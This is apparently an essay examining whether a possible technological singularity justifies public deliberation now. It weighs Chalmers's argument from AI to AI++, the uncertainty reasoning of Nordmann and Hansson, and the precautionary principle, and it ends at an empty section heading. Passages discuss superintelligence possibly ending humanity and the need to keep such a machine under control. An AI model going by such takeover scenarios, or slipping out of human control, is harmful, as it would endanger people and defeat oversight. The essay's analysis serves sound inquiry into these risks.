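# Whether the Possibility of a Technological Singularity Justifies Public Deliberation Now

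## The argument and the meaning of its terms

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level because each generation of intelligent systems builds a more capable one. Writers on the subject call this self-reinforcing process an intelligence explosion and its product superintelligence, a system whose intelligence far exceeds that of the most capable humans in nearly all fields. Experts disagree about whether a singularity will happen. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that the possibility is reason enough to discuss it now, and some want the general public to join in. Public deliberation means informed, reasoned discussion among citizens, not just specialists, aimed at shaping collective decisions. The claim that it should begin now is weaker than either the claim that a singularity will happen or the claim that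 governments should restrict AI.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) based the case on what is at stake. If there is "even a small chance" of a singularity, he wrote, "we would do well to think about what forms it might take" and whether people can influence the outcome for the better. He had in mind good outcomes such as a cure for every known disease and an end to poverty, and bad ones such as the end of the human race. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answered 26 commentaries on the article, he wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, it is "pretty clearly a good idea for at least a hundred people" to be thinking hard about it now.

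Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, gave a similar reason for writing his 2015 book on the singularity for a wide readership. Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book* quotes him on the consequences of human-level AI: "even if it's decades away, we need to start talking about them now."

The statistician I. J. Good made the same argument more than forty years earlier. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of very intelligent machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Good's argument that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon is small, the repercussions would be so enormous that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". Good hoped that people would thoroughly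 discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980.

### Where the idea comes from

Good had been working towards the idea for years. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. At that stage Good expected an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but added that he might be wrong and that machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful".

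Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. The first one would be the last invention that humans need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops before this condition, but a longer quotation in Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, includes it. Good's paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

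Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and developed it in the 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all". If a single neuron does far more computing than most researchers supposed, for example, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

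### Three senses of "singularity"

People use the word "singularity" for at least three different things. Chalmers credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with sorting the uses into schools. One school, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, uses it for accelerating change, in which technology advances ever faster until its consequences become unpredictable. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in a similar sense in an early remark, which Vinge quotes at second hand, about ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge observes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

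Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A computer science page at the University of Oxford adds a loss of control, describing a point in AI's development beyond which people can neither predict nor control how their world will go. Good's sense, the intelligence explosion, specifies a mechanism in which systems build better systems. Vinge's and Good's senses overlap, since Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would make prediction fail, but they define the event by different features. Imperial College London's account of Shanahan's subject is looser, requiring only that artificial or enhanced biological intelligence overtake humans. It doesn't mention systems that build better systems.

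"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical reading, which combines the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion". Suppose that designers double computing speed with every two years of their work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four, so infinitely many doublings would take place within four years. Physics rules out anything infinite here, as Chalmers grants. He uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

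The case for deliberation depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Accelerating change could continue without any machine becoming cleverer than its makers, so it is easier to believe in, but it is also a less extreme prospect. If the singularity is a limit to prediction, citizens cannot compare outcomes beyond it and can discuss only what comes before. An intelligence explosion is a definite process, so people can look for evidence for it and obstacles to it. An advocate who combined the likelihood of accelerating change with the stakes of an intelligence explosion would be describing neither. This report therefore uses "singularity" without qualification to mean the event that an intelligence explosion would produce.

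### From AI to AI++

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a higher bar than ordinary usage sets. "AI+" is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

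- **Equivalence:** there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. The time frame is generous, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Earlier writers had named specific years. Good expected his machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021, though he later dropped that estimate. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

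Chalmers gives two reasons for the equivalence premise. The brain appears to be a machine that people will probably become able to emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise relies on the fact that methods such as machine learning usually leave room for improvement once they work at all. The argument depends most on the amplification premise, which relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

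Simple arithmetic shows why the proportionality thesis matters. If each generation's capacity is δ times its maker's, where δ is constant and greater than 1, capacity grows by a factor of δⁿ after n generations, and a hundredfold gain takes log 100 / log δ generations. With gains of 10% a generation, 49 generations suffice. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never gets much beyond a fifth, and there is no explosion. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion, though he thinks the proportionality thesis has some plausibility.

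Chalmers restates the argument without the notion of intelligence for readers who doubt that it is a single thing. This version requires only a capacity that improves the ability to create systems with more of that same capacity (his example is programming skill) and a correlation between that capacity and the ones people care about. The correlation is a substantive assumption, which he finds more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

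Chalmers defines "defeaters" as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Had he defined them as anything that would prevent a singularity, the conclusion would have been nearly empty. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People or the machines themselves may not want to build a successor, or may actively stop others from building one. Chalmers thinks the motivational defeaters are the most likely. The argument therefore leaves room for collective choice, since someone could accept all three premises and still expect no singularity because they think societies will decide against it.

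He set out the argument premise by premise so that anyone who rejected a singularity would have to say which step was wrong. In his reply, he said this had partly worked. He counted about seven of the 26 commentaries as wholeheartedly sceptical, and said four of those did not really engage the premises.

### Four responses and what they cost

Even if a singularity deserves thought, it remains open who should do the thinking and what should come of it. A reason strong enough to justify specialist study may be far too weak to justify restricting AI development, because the possible responses differ in how much they demand. Specialist study is the least demanding, since it needs only some researchers and their salaries. Public deliberation requires more, because it takes up the time of citizens and organisers and some of the attention of the press and legislators. Preparatory policy, such as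 funding research on the control of advanced systems or drawing up emergency plans, commits public money and authority before anyone knows whether the event is coming. Restriction limits or forbids some kinds of AI development, and so gives up whatever good that development would have done.

Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity justifies having a hundred people think about it. His argument supports specialist study, but not citizens' assemblies or parliamentary debates. A hundred people make up a small research field, which would cost the world very little. Chalmers was replying to Drew McDermott and Daniel Dennett, who thought other topics were more important. He answered that a hundred people on the singularity would still leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. His stated aim was to reach academic philosophers and scientists.

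He does give one reason that might seem to support a broader conclusion. He concedes that the thinking may not improve the outcome much, but argues that nobody can make a reasoned judgment about that without "doing a good bit of thinking first". This is a good argument for a preliminary inquiry, but a hundred people could carry it out, and they might conclude either that wider discussion would help or that it would waste everyone's time.

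Good's proposed association would not necessarily have involved the public either, since it could have been a body of experts. Shanahan comes closer to public deliberation. He hoped that students, IT professionals and interested members of the public would read his book, and he wanted to "raise awareness" because few people, even in AI, knew the basic concepts. Awareness is a precondition for deliberation, but informing readers does not yet give them a part in any decision. It is also unclear how many people "we" includes in "we need to start talking".

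Vinge's pessimism is about restriction. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Chalmers heard a similar view from cadets and staff at West Point, whose consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+ because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. If they were right, restriction by one country is futile or worse. This objection does not apply to deliberation, of which the West Point discussion was a small example.

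### The six premises

Neither Chalmers nor Shanahan sets out everything that a case for public deliberation now would require. The full argument needs six premises.

1. The probability of a singularity is not negligible.
2. The effects of a singularity would be very large and hard to reverse.
3. Deliberation could improve those effects.
4. Starting now does better than waiting.
5. The public should take part, not only specialists.
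6. The benefits of deliberating exceed the costs, including any attention it takes from present harms.

Premise 6 comes close to stating the conclusion, and premises 1 to 5 mainly support the part of it about benefits. The present harms it mentions are those AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, and loss of privacy and jobs. The 1% in Chalmers's reply is hypothetical ("if there is even a 1% chance"), not an estimate, so it does not establish premise 1. The support he offers for premise 1 is the argument from AI to AI++.

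On premise 2, Chalmers points out that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values. People who disliked the result might have little power to undo it. The effects need not involve physical destruction. Tech Human's *The Technological Singularity*, a review of Shanahan's book, quotes Shanahan as expecting events to throw into question "what it means to be human".

In premise 3, the difference made is the amount by which deliberation would change the chance of a good outcome if a singularity came. Chalmers describes one way a difference could arise. The designers of early systems may be able to choose what those systems value, and the systems may pass their values on to their successors, so the designers' choice could have lasting effects. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent a singularity if it was possible at all, but he still believed that people have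 "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He cautioned that, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Whether public discussion would affect the designers' choice, and whether it would improve it, are further questions.

A sceptic about the singularity can accept much of this argument. Premises 2 and 3 describe only what the effects would be, and what could improve them, if a singularity came, so someone who thinks it very unlikely can agree with both. She can also accept premise 4 if she thinks that institutions learn slowly, and premise 5 on the ground that decisions affecting everyone should not belong to a few experts. She can even accept premise 1 if the probability she assigns to a singularity, though low, is high enough that she would not ignore it in other matters. She is most likely to dispute premise 6, because a low probability reduces the expected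 benefits of discussion but not its drawbacks. Only someone who considers a singularity impossible, or nearly so, must reject premise 1. That person may still see some value in the discussion for other reasons. Penguin Random House's description of Shanahan's book connects the subject with the question of what humans want as a species, which people can ask without expecting machines to make it unavoidable.

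People who believe a singularity is coming can still reject the conclusion. Someone who is certain that nothing anyone says will alter its course denies premise 3. Someone who expects it in three hundred years may deny premise 4. An engineer who thinks the problem is purely technical will deny premise 5.

It is harder to place someone who neither accepts nor rejects premise 1 because she sees no way to put a probability on an unprecedented event. Chalmers's phrase "even a small chance" gives her little help, since she does not know whether the chance is small, large or nil.

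## Reasoning from a possibility when no probability is known

Someone who cannot put a probability on a singularity can still say that one is possible. But people call both time travel and a cure for cancer "possible", so the claim means little until she explains what kind of possibility she has in mind. She then has to explain why that possibility is a reason to act.

### Kinds of possibility

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann orders claims about technology by how much they require. Each kind of claim in the table must also meet the requirements of the kinds above it.

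| Kind | Requirement | Nordmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | It involves no contradiction. | Time travel qualifies, but a circle with corners doesn't. |
| Physically possible | It breaks no law of nature. | A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan qualifies, but a perpetual motion machine doesn't. |
| Technically possible | It lies within human capability and the conditions on this planet. | An economy that runs on hydrogen qualifies, but the mountain of gold doesn't. |
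| Feasible | It doesn't defeat its own purpose, and it fits a given world's infrastructure, money, laws and attitudes. | A tunnel under the Atlantic doesn't qualify. |
| Plausible | People can readily imagine it and wouldn't be terribly surprised if it happened. | Horse-drawn buses are feasible today but not plausible. |

In this scheme, only what is plausible can be given a probability. Human brains show that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, but by themselves they don't show that people can build such a system. They show even less about AI++, since nobody has an example of a mind that far beyond the human one. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) objects that many promises about nanotechnology skip a similar step, because the people making them assume that engineers can make whatever the laws of nature allow.

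By contrast, something is epistemically possible for a group if it is compatible with what the group knows. If a coin has landed under a cup, heads and tails are both epistemically possible for anyone who hasn't looked, although the result is settled. Philosophers call something a "real possibility" if the world itself leaves it open, whatever anyone knows. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, argues that people can judge real possibility only through epistemic possibility. In his view, calling an event really possible means that it is compatible with what is known and that this knowledge includes everything there is to know about the event.

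Betz also calls a hypothesis "verified" as possible if someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, and "falsified" if someone has shown that it is false given that knowledge. Many hypotheses are neither. "Nobody has shown that a singularity can't happen" therefore means only that the possibility is unfalsified. To verify it, someone would have to show that the whole sequence from AI to AI++ is consistent with what people know about computing, resources and the returns on research. Chalmers's arithmetic shows what follows if each generation improves on its maker by a constant factor, but not that a constant factor fits the facts. Similarly, Betz says that in climate science it is a substantial assumption that a model of a complex system can verify possibilities about that system.

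### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. They speak of uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or known too imprecisely to be useful. Most theories of uncertainty assume everything else about the decision is clear. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, points out that in real life it often isn't. He uses "great uncertainty" for cases where people may also not know what their options are, what consequences those options might have, whether they can rely on the experts, or how they should value the outcomes.

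Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, but a singularity fits his description at every point. Nobody knows whether designers will be able to choose what a superintelligence values, so even the list of options is unclear. Vinge thought that prediction fails beyond the event, which would leave many of the consequences unknown. Experts disagree, and people may differ, or be unable to decide, about whether a world run by wiser successors would be a triumph or a loss. Hansson adds that the good effects of a future technology are as uncertain as the bad ones. Enthusiasts and critics of nanotechnology each saw the uncertainty in the other side's predictions and played it down in their own. Predictions that a singularity would cure every disease therefore call for as much caution as predictions that it would end the human race.

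An expert's estimate does not make the probability known. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that exact figures from experts make a decision one of known probabilities only for someone who is certain that the figures are right. Experts have made mistakes before, and a rational person allows for more of them. A citizen who hears Chalmers's guess that human-level AI before 2100 is more likely than not learns his opinion but still does not know the probability.

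Some statisticians disagree with this approach because they hold that probability can represent every form of uncertainty. In their view, a person who says she has no probability hasn't worked it out yet. She could, for example, treat every outcome as equally likely until she has data. Betz notes that most Bayesian statisticians (those who treat probabilities as degrees of belief) seem to concede that no such starting point is free of subjective choice. This matters for a singularity because the figure she picks will depend more on how she divides up the outcomes than on any evidence. If her outcomes are "singularity" and "no singularity", a singularity gets a probability of one-half, but if they are "singularity", "slow progress", "stagnation" and "collapse", it gets one-quarter.

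### Arguments from a mere possibility

Without probabilities, people tend to argue from what could happen. Hansson calls an argument a mere possibility argument if it draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that a course of action may have certain consequences. It comes in two forms:

- **Negative:** A can lead to B. People should avoid B. So they should not do A.
- **Positive:** A can lead to B. People should bring about B. So they should do A.

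If A is the development of nanotechnology, B might be a new means of mind control in the negative form and tiny devices that clear blocked arteries in the positive form. The same research programme then appears both forbidden and required, which suggests that these forms of argument prove too much.

Yet Hansson thinks some such arguments are good. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it may be loaded. He should listen, even though there is no reason to believe that it is loaded. Putting the pistol down would spoil only a joke and could do no comparable harm, and everyone understands how a loaded pistol kills.

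In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson gives the polywater scare of 1969 as an example of unsound reasoning from a possibility. Polywater was an alleged form of water that would supposedly grow until it had replaced all ordinary water, destroying all life on Earth. Some people proposed precautions, but the alleged properties were chemically very implausible, and scientists soon showed that the substance did not exist. Hansson sees no reason to have singled out polywater from the many other chemical catastrophes that a person could invent. He quotes Michael King and colleagues, who observe that some newly synthesised chemical might start a chain reaction and destroy the ozone layer, but think it would be ridiculous to prohibit all chemical synthesis for that reason. Hansson adds that such a ban would end the development of new medicines.

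Anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Causes branch in chaotic ways, so almost any action can be connected to an extremely good or bad result. Almost anything people do could start a quarrel that grows into a war, but so could doing something else, or nothing. A possibility that applies equally to every option cannot help anyone choose between them. Hansson recommends leaving such a possibility out of most deliberations unless there is some reason to think it more credible for one option than for the others.

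The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism illustrates what such a reason would look like. Studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but science cannot prove that the vaccine never contributes to a single case. Hansson replies that nobody has described a plausible mechanism. Without one, the claim is possible only in the sense that skipping ropes, merry-go-rounds or strawberry ice cream might cause autism, or that the vaccine might protect against it. The claim lacks a reason to suspect the vaccine rather than something else in a child's life.

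He warns of two mistakes people make when they overlook this endless supply of possibilities. One is to consider only those that somebody has already put forward. The other is to pick those that suit an opinion they already hold. He thinks the danger of a lopsided selection is greatest where rich or passionate groups have mobilised on one side of an issue. Discussion of the singularity is open to both mistakes because a few vivid stories of rescue and ruin dominate it.

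People often respond to a challenge by changing the kind of argument they are making. In an example of Hansson's, one person says that cigarettes can kill, and another answers that the newspapers say the same of eggs, meat and milk. The first then replies that about half of all smokers die early because of smoking, which changes the argument from one based on a mere possibility to one based on a probability. Someone who responds to doubts about a singularity by citing an estimate of its probability makes the same change, and their argument then depends on the estimate being a good one.

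### Does deliberation pass Hansson's tests?

Hansson proposes two tests for these arguments, and both involve looking for a rival possibility. The argument "A singularity may come, so deliberate now" must first be restated in his form, because the singularity is not a consequence of deliberation. Let A be public deliberation now, and let B be a better outcome if a singularity comes. The argument is then positive: A can lead to B, people should want B, so they should do A.

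The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could have an opposite result. The argument fails if A could also lead to some B′ that is at least as plausible as B and at least as urgent to prevent as B is to bring about. Hansson illustrates the test with a military argument against nanotechnology, which is that insect-sized flying robots could be used to attack people. An opponent of this argument can reply that such robots could just as well gather intelligence, and that states that know more about each other may be less likely to go to war. The critic of nanotechnology may then point to terrorists, and the opponent may answer that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, but he values the test because it makes people examine each argument's assumptions.

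For deliberation, B′ could be a groundless fear that persists. Hansson's first example is genetic engineering. In July 1974 researchers voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in February 1975 a conference agreed that the dangers were manageable and that work could resume with safeguards. More than four decades later, activists and some ethicists still describe the technology as new and its effects as largely unknown. His second example is the lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men, which countries introduced in the early 1980s to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when Hansson wrote.

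These cases only partly support the worry. The scientists of 1974 and 1975 deliberated and reached a decision that Hansson considers right. The donation ban was a policy, which is harder to withdraw than a discussion. A lasting and needless fear of AI would do real harm, perhaps including the loss of useful medicine. But preventing it would be less urgent than preventing a badly handled singularity, so it doesn't meet the test's conditions.

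Deliberation might also make the outcome of a singularity worse, and this possibility does meet the urgency condition. A frightened public could press its government to stop a careful developer while careless ones elsewhere carried on. Talk about the enormous power of superintelligence could also persuade more governments to race for it, which the consensus among Chalmers's audience at West Point makes easy to imagine. If bare possibility is all that counts, these possibilities count as much as the possibility that deliberation helps. Under Hansson's test, two possibilities count equally when nobody can tell which is more plausible. The bare argument for deliberation therefore fails unless its advocate can say why deliberation is more likely to help than to harm, which is the role of premise 3.

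Hansson notes that when the rival effect is only as urgent as the original one, the test cancels the argument without proving the opposite conclusion, so failing in this way does not show that people should stay silent. Deliberation also differs from the actions in his examples because the participants can discuss the harm they might do. A citizens' panel, for example, can take into account that a national ban might give the lead to someone less careful. This gives some reason to expect informed, reasoned discussion to do more good than harm, though the same reason does not apply to a panic or a publicity campaign.

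In the test of alternative causes, we hold the result fixed and vary the action. The argument fails if the desired outcome, or one at least as good, is no less plausible without the action. Hansson considers the objection that nanotechnology will create a "nano divide" between those who have it and those who don't. Unequal access is just as likely with any other useful technology, including whatever would receive the money if nanotechnology did not, so this is not an objection to nanotechnology in particular. Similarly, the promise of cheap desalination may be a reason to fund science in general, but it is not a reason to fund nanotechnology specifically without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do the job.

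Applying this test to deliberation means asking whether a singularity could go just as well without it. Engineers might solve the control problem by themselves, ordinary debate about AI regulation might produce the same safeguards, or a discussion held twenty years later might work as well. The bare argument doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, so premises 4 and 5 need separate support.

The test also applies to the choice of subject. The argument "something enormous may happen, so discuss it" applies equally to new pathogens, attempts to cool the climate and inventions that nobody has thought of. If the case for discussing a singularity is only this, it resembles the desalination argument, and it would justify public discussion of future technology in general but not special attention to a singularity.

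### Is the mechanism specific enough?

Whether the argument avoids this difficulty depends on what "singularity" means. Almost any powerful technology could accelerate change or limit prediction, so those two senses give no reason to concentrate on AI. An intelligence explosion is different because fusion power or a better vaccine would not cause one.

A specific mechanism is not enough, however. Polywater had a similar self-reinforcing mechanism, in which the substance would turn ordinary water into more of itself, but chemistry gave strong grounds for rejecting it. There were also strong grounds for rejecting the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Hansson observes that particles of the same or higher energy already bombard the planet from space, so such a disaster would presumably have happened long ago.

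No comparable evidence rules out an intelligence explosion. There is no natural record of machines designing better machines from which to judge the danger. Rapidly diminishing returns would prevent an explosion, but known laws do not settle how fast returns would diminish, as they can settle some questions in chemistry. The amplification premise is also still unproven. In Betz's terms, the full sequence is a possibility that nobody has verified or falsified. The case for it is stronger than the case for polywater but weaker than the case that a loaded pistol could fire, since everyone knows how a pistol works. An intelligence explosion is therefore a sensible subject of inquiry, though a specific and unrefuted mechanism may still be improbable.

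Hansson mentions some further criteria for deciding which uncertain effects are serious: whether they are novel, whether they lack limits in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems in balance. A singularity would be novel, and its effects might have no obvious boundary, but these features don't help us judge whether it will happen. Betz regards arguments that set one possible effect against another as weak and preliminary, because fuller considerations will eventually replace them. That seems a fair description of Hansson's tests here, which identify what an advocate still has to show.

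### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann objects to how such arguments begin. An "if and then" statement, as he describes it in *If and Then*, opens with a possible technical development and ends with a consequence that seems to need immediate attention. The development goes from possible to inevitable between the two halves, although nobody has offered any evidence for the change. He calls this foreshortening the conditional.

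Nordmann's clearest example is about life extension. It is legitimate to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version drops the "if" and accuses anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder now, however remote its success may be. Nordmann also lists an AI case. Some futurologists say that if smarter machines increasingly act on their own, legislators must change the criminal law so that courts can hold the machines to account. The call for legal reform then remains after the "if" has been dropped.

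Exponential curves make it easier to treat a possibility as a prediction. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which helped paralysed patients to spell out words. The devices transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. According to the minutes, communication might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objects that there was no trend from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts, so there was no curve to extend. A curve for one capacity gives a date for another only if the two are connected, and whether they are is also a question when someone uses a record of faster computers to predict machines that design their successors.

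Nordmann also accuses the philosopher Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, and that it is therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann says Bostrom infers equal probability from a lack of certainty. That is too harsh, since in the passage Nordmann quotes, Bostrom concludes only that people should consider a possibility and does not claim equal odds. Nordmann makes a better objection when he argues that, if being unable to rule something out is sufficient reason to take it seriously, the same once applied to polywater and to everything else in the endless supply of possibilities Hansson describes. He contrasts Bostrom's argument with the debate on global warming, in which the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real,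 or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it.

The objection applies less to Chalmers's case for deliberation than to Shanahan's. Chalmers argues that people should think about a singularity because there may be one, which doesn't require them to assume that it will come. Shanahan is less careful when he says that people must start talking "even if it's decades away". His "if" concerns only the date, and it leaves the listener to suppose that human-level AI is on its way. A public discussion would make the same mistake on a larger scale if it opened by asking what rights superintelligent machines should have. It could avoid the mistake by opening with whether a singularity is credible and what evidence would settle the matter.

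Questions about life after a singularity raise a further difficulty, which Nordmann calls "plausibility squared". In a world where machines could read minds, the police might plausibly arrest people before they committed any crime. This judgement about an imagined world relies on a separate judgement that such a world will follow from ours. People who make such claims also have to imagine what they would value after the change, which Nordmann thinks they cannot do. If they use their present values instead, they impose those values on people who may not share them.

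Nordmann suggests two ways to remove the reference to the future. Participants can treat the imagined world as an alternative to their own and ask whether it is attractive enough to justify funding research now. Or they can discuss the claim as a direct extension of current research, with no leap to a different kind of world. Citizens could take the first approach to an intelligence explosion without estimating its probability, by asking whether they want people to try to build machines that design their own successors. This question concerns present choices and suits public deliberation rather well.

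Nordmann accepts public debate in which visions of the future are a backdrop against which a society reflects on itself. He says philosophers take strange scenarios seriously enough to learn from them, but not seriously enough to believe them. His stronger worry is that speculation diverts scarce ethical concern from urgent problems. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether the scenario helps justify research that somebody is already funding. In 2007 he placed Bostrom's intelligent machines among the incredible futures. By his own rule, that verdict has to change if laboratories fund work on AI that improves AI, because money and talent are then already going towards that vision.

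### Replies to Nordmann

Rebecca Roache, one of the first philosophers to respond to this criticism of speculative ethics, argued that likelihood is the wrong thing to focus on. In a passage that Hansson quotes, she says that some very unlikely events would be so bad that it is best to prepare for them, and she mentions the lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore everything improbable. But calculating net benefits requires at least rough probabilities, which are missing under great uncertainty. Hansson counts the passage as a mere possibility argument. Her example is also a poor one, because physicists had a good reason to dismiss the danger alleged in the lawsuit. Nordmann says of the same case that an enormous consequence cannot make up for a story's implausibility.

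Armin Grunwald accepts that ethics depends on assumptions about the future, and asks ethicists to examine how much anyone knows about them. He considers speculation legitimate as long as nobody presents it as practical advice. That examination answers Nordmann's complaint directly, because the fault in a foreshortened conditional is that it hides how little people know. An organiser who followed Grunwald would tell participants which steps towards a singularity have evidence behind them and which are conjecture.

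*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which deals mainly with computing, defends speculative thinking on the grounds that it lets neglected values emerge and allows people to reframe issues and ask questions that might otherwise go unasked. These benefits don't depend on whether the imagined technology ever arrives. But imagining something else might produce them equally well, so they are a weak reason for choosing the singularity as the topic.

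Urueña (2022) objects that Nordmann overlooks the variety of ways to anticipate the future. Some people predict, but others compare several scenarios to see which present choices matter. Urueña acknowledges that Nordmann's complaint about treating one future as settled was aimed at speculative ethics, not every attempt to look ahead. Deliberation need not treat any future as settled either. There is still no agreed way to decide which futures deserve consideration. Hopster, who writes about how moral values may change, agrees with Nordmann that possibilities with no serious chance of becoming real are a distraction. He says that some test of plausibility is necessary, but that few people have thought about exactly what it should be.

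### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle offers another way to argue without probabilities. Its versions hold that people may have to guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur, but they differ on what follows. Prescriptive versions require action, such as banning a technology until its makers show that it is safe. An "argumentative" version, as Per Sandin and his co-authors used the term in 2002, applies only to the debate and holds that uncertainty about a threat is no reason to stop discussing it.

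The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong prescriptive versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. Continuing to develop AI might end in disaster, so the principle forbids it. Stopping might prevent medical advances that would have saved lives, so the principle forbids that too, along with any compromise that carries a grave danger. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, calls this result "decisional paralysis" and says that philosophers of precaution have learned to avoid it. They now agree that a sound principle must consider all the options, including leaving things as they are, and must take into account the downsides of precautions. Daniel Steel adds that precautions must be proportionate to the threat.

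Stephen Gardiner avoids the paralysis by limiting when the principle applies. Betz cites his conditions as an example of this strategy and notes that Sunstein argues for a weaker set. For Gardiner, choosing the option with the least bad worst case makes sense if people lack reliable probabilities, if they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and if the alternatives could have unacceptable results. The threats must also be realistic. A ban on advanced AI has trouble meeting the condition about gains, since most people would care a great deal about a cure for every disease. Deliberation meets it more easily, because it takes some time and money but leaves the cure possible. However, a person without probabilities cannot settle whether the threat is realistic.

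Sunstein's objection that a principle forbids every course of action does not apply to the argumentative version, which forbids none. A related problem is that people would never finish if they had to discuss every uncertain threat, because new ones are easy to invent. The argumentative version avoids this problem only if we read it modestly, as ruling out one bad reason for ending a discussion, namely that nobody knows whether the threat is real. People may still end a discussion for good reasons. Chemists were entitled to stop discussing polywater because they had evidence against it, and a parliament may decline a topic because another is more pressing.

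On that reading, the principle gives only limited support to the case for deliberation. A sceptic can no longer dismiss a singularity just because it is speculative, but an advocate also cannot dismiss the warning that deliberation may do harm just because it is unproven. The principle gives no positive reason to raise either subject.

Reasoning from a possibility also leaves open how much discussion is enough. In Munthe's account, anyone who faces a gap in knowledge must decide whether to act anyway or wait and learn more, and how much to spend on learning. Institutions often settle this by rule, as when regulators specify what kind of evidence a new drug needs. He thinks such rules lose their authority when the possible harm is the destruction of everything that matters, because no amount of inquiry then seems too much. The threat becomes a "black hole" that could swallow every other project.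 Steel asks people to minimise the cost of whatever level of precaution they choose, but that doesn't determine which level they should choose.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has replied that he and others who worry about such threats ask only for a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe asks why a moderate amount is enough if the stakes are as high as they say. An advocate of deliberation about a singularity faces the same question if she asks for a few citizens' assemblies rather than a few thousand. She can answer that each further assembly would teach people less than the last while costing as much. This answer is sensible, but it works only if the stakes are not so high that they outweigh every ordinary cost.

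## Whether the probability is more than negligible

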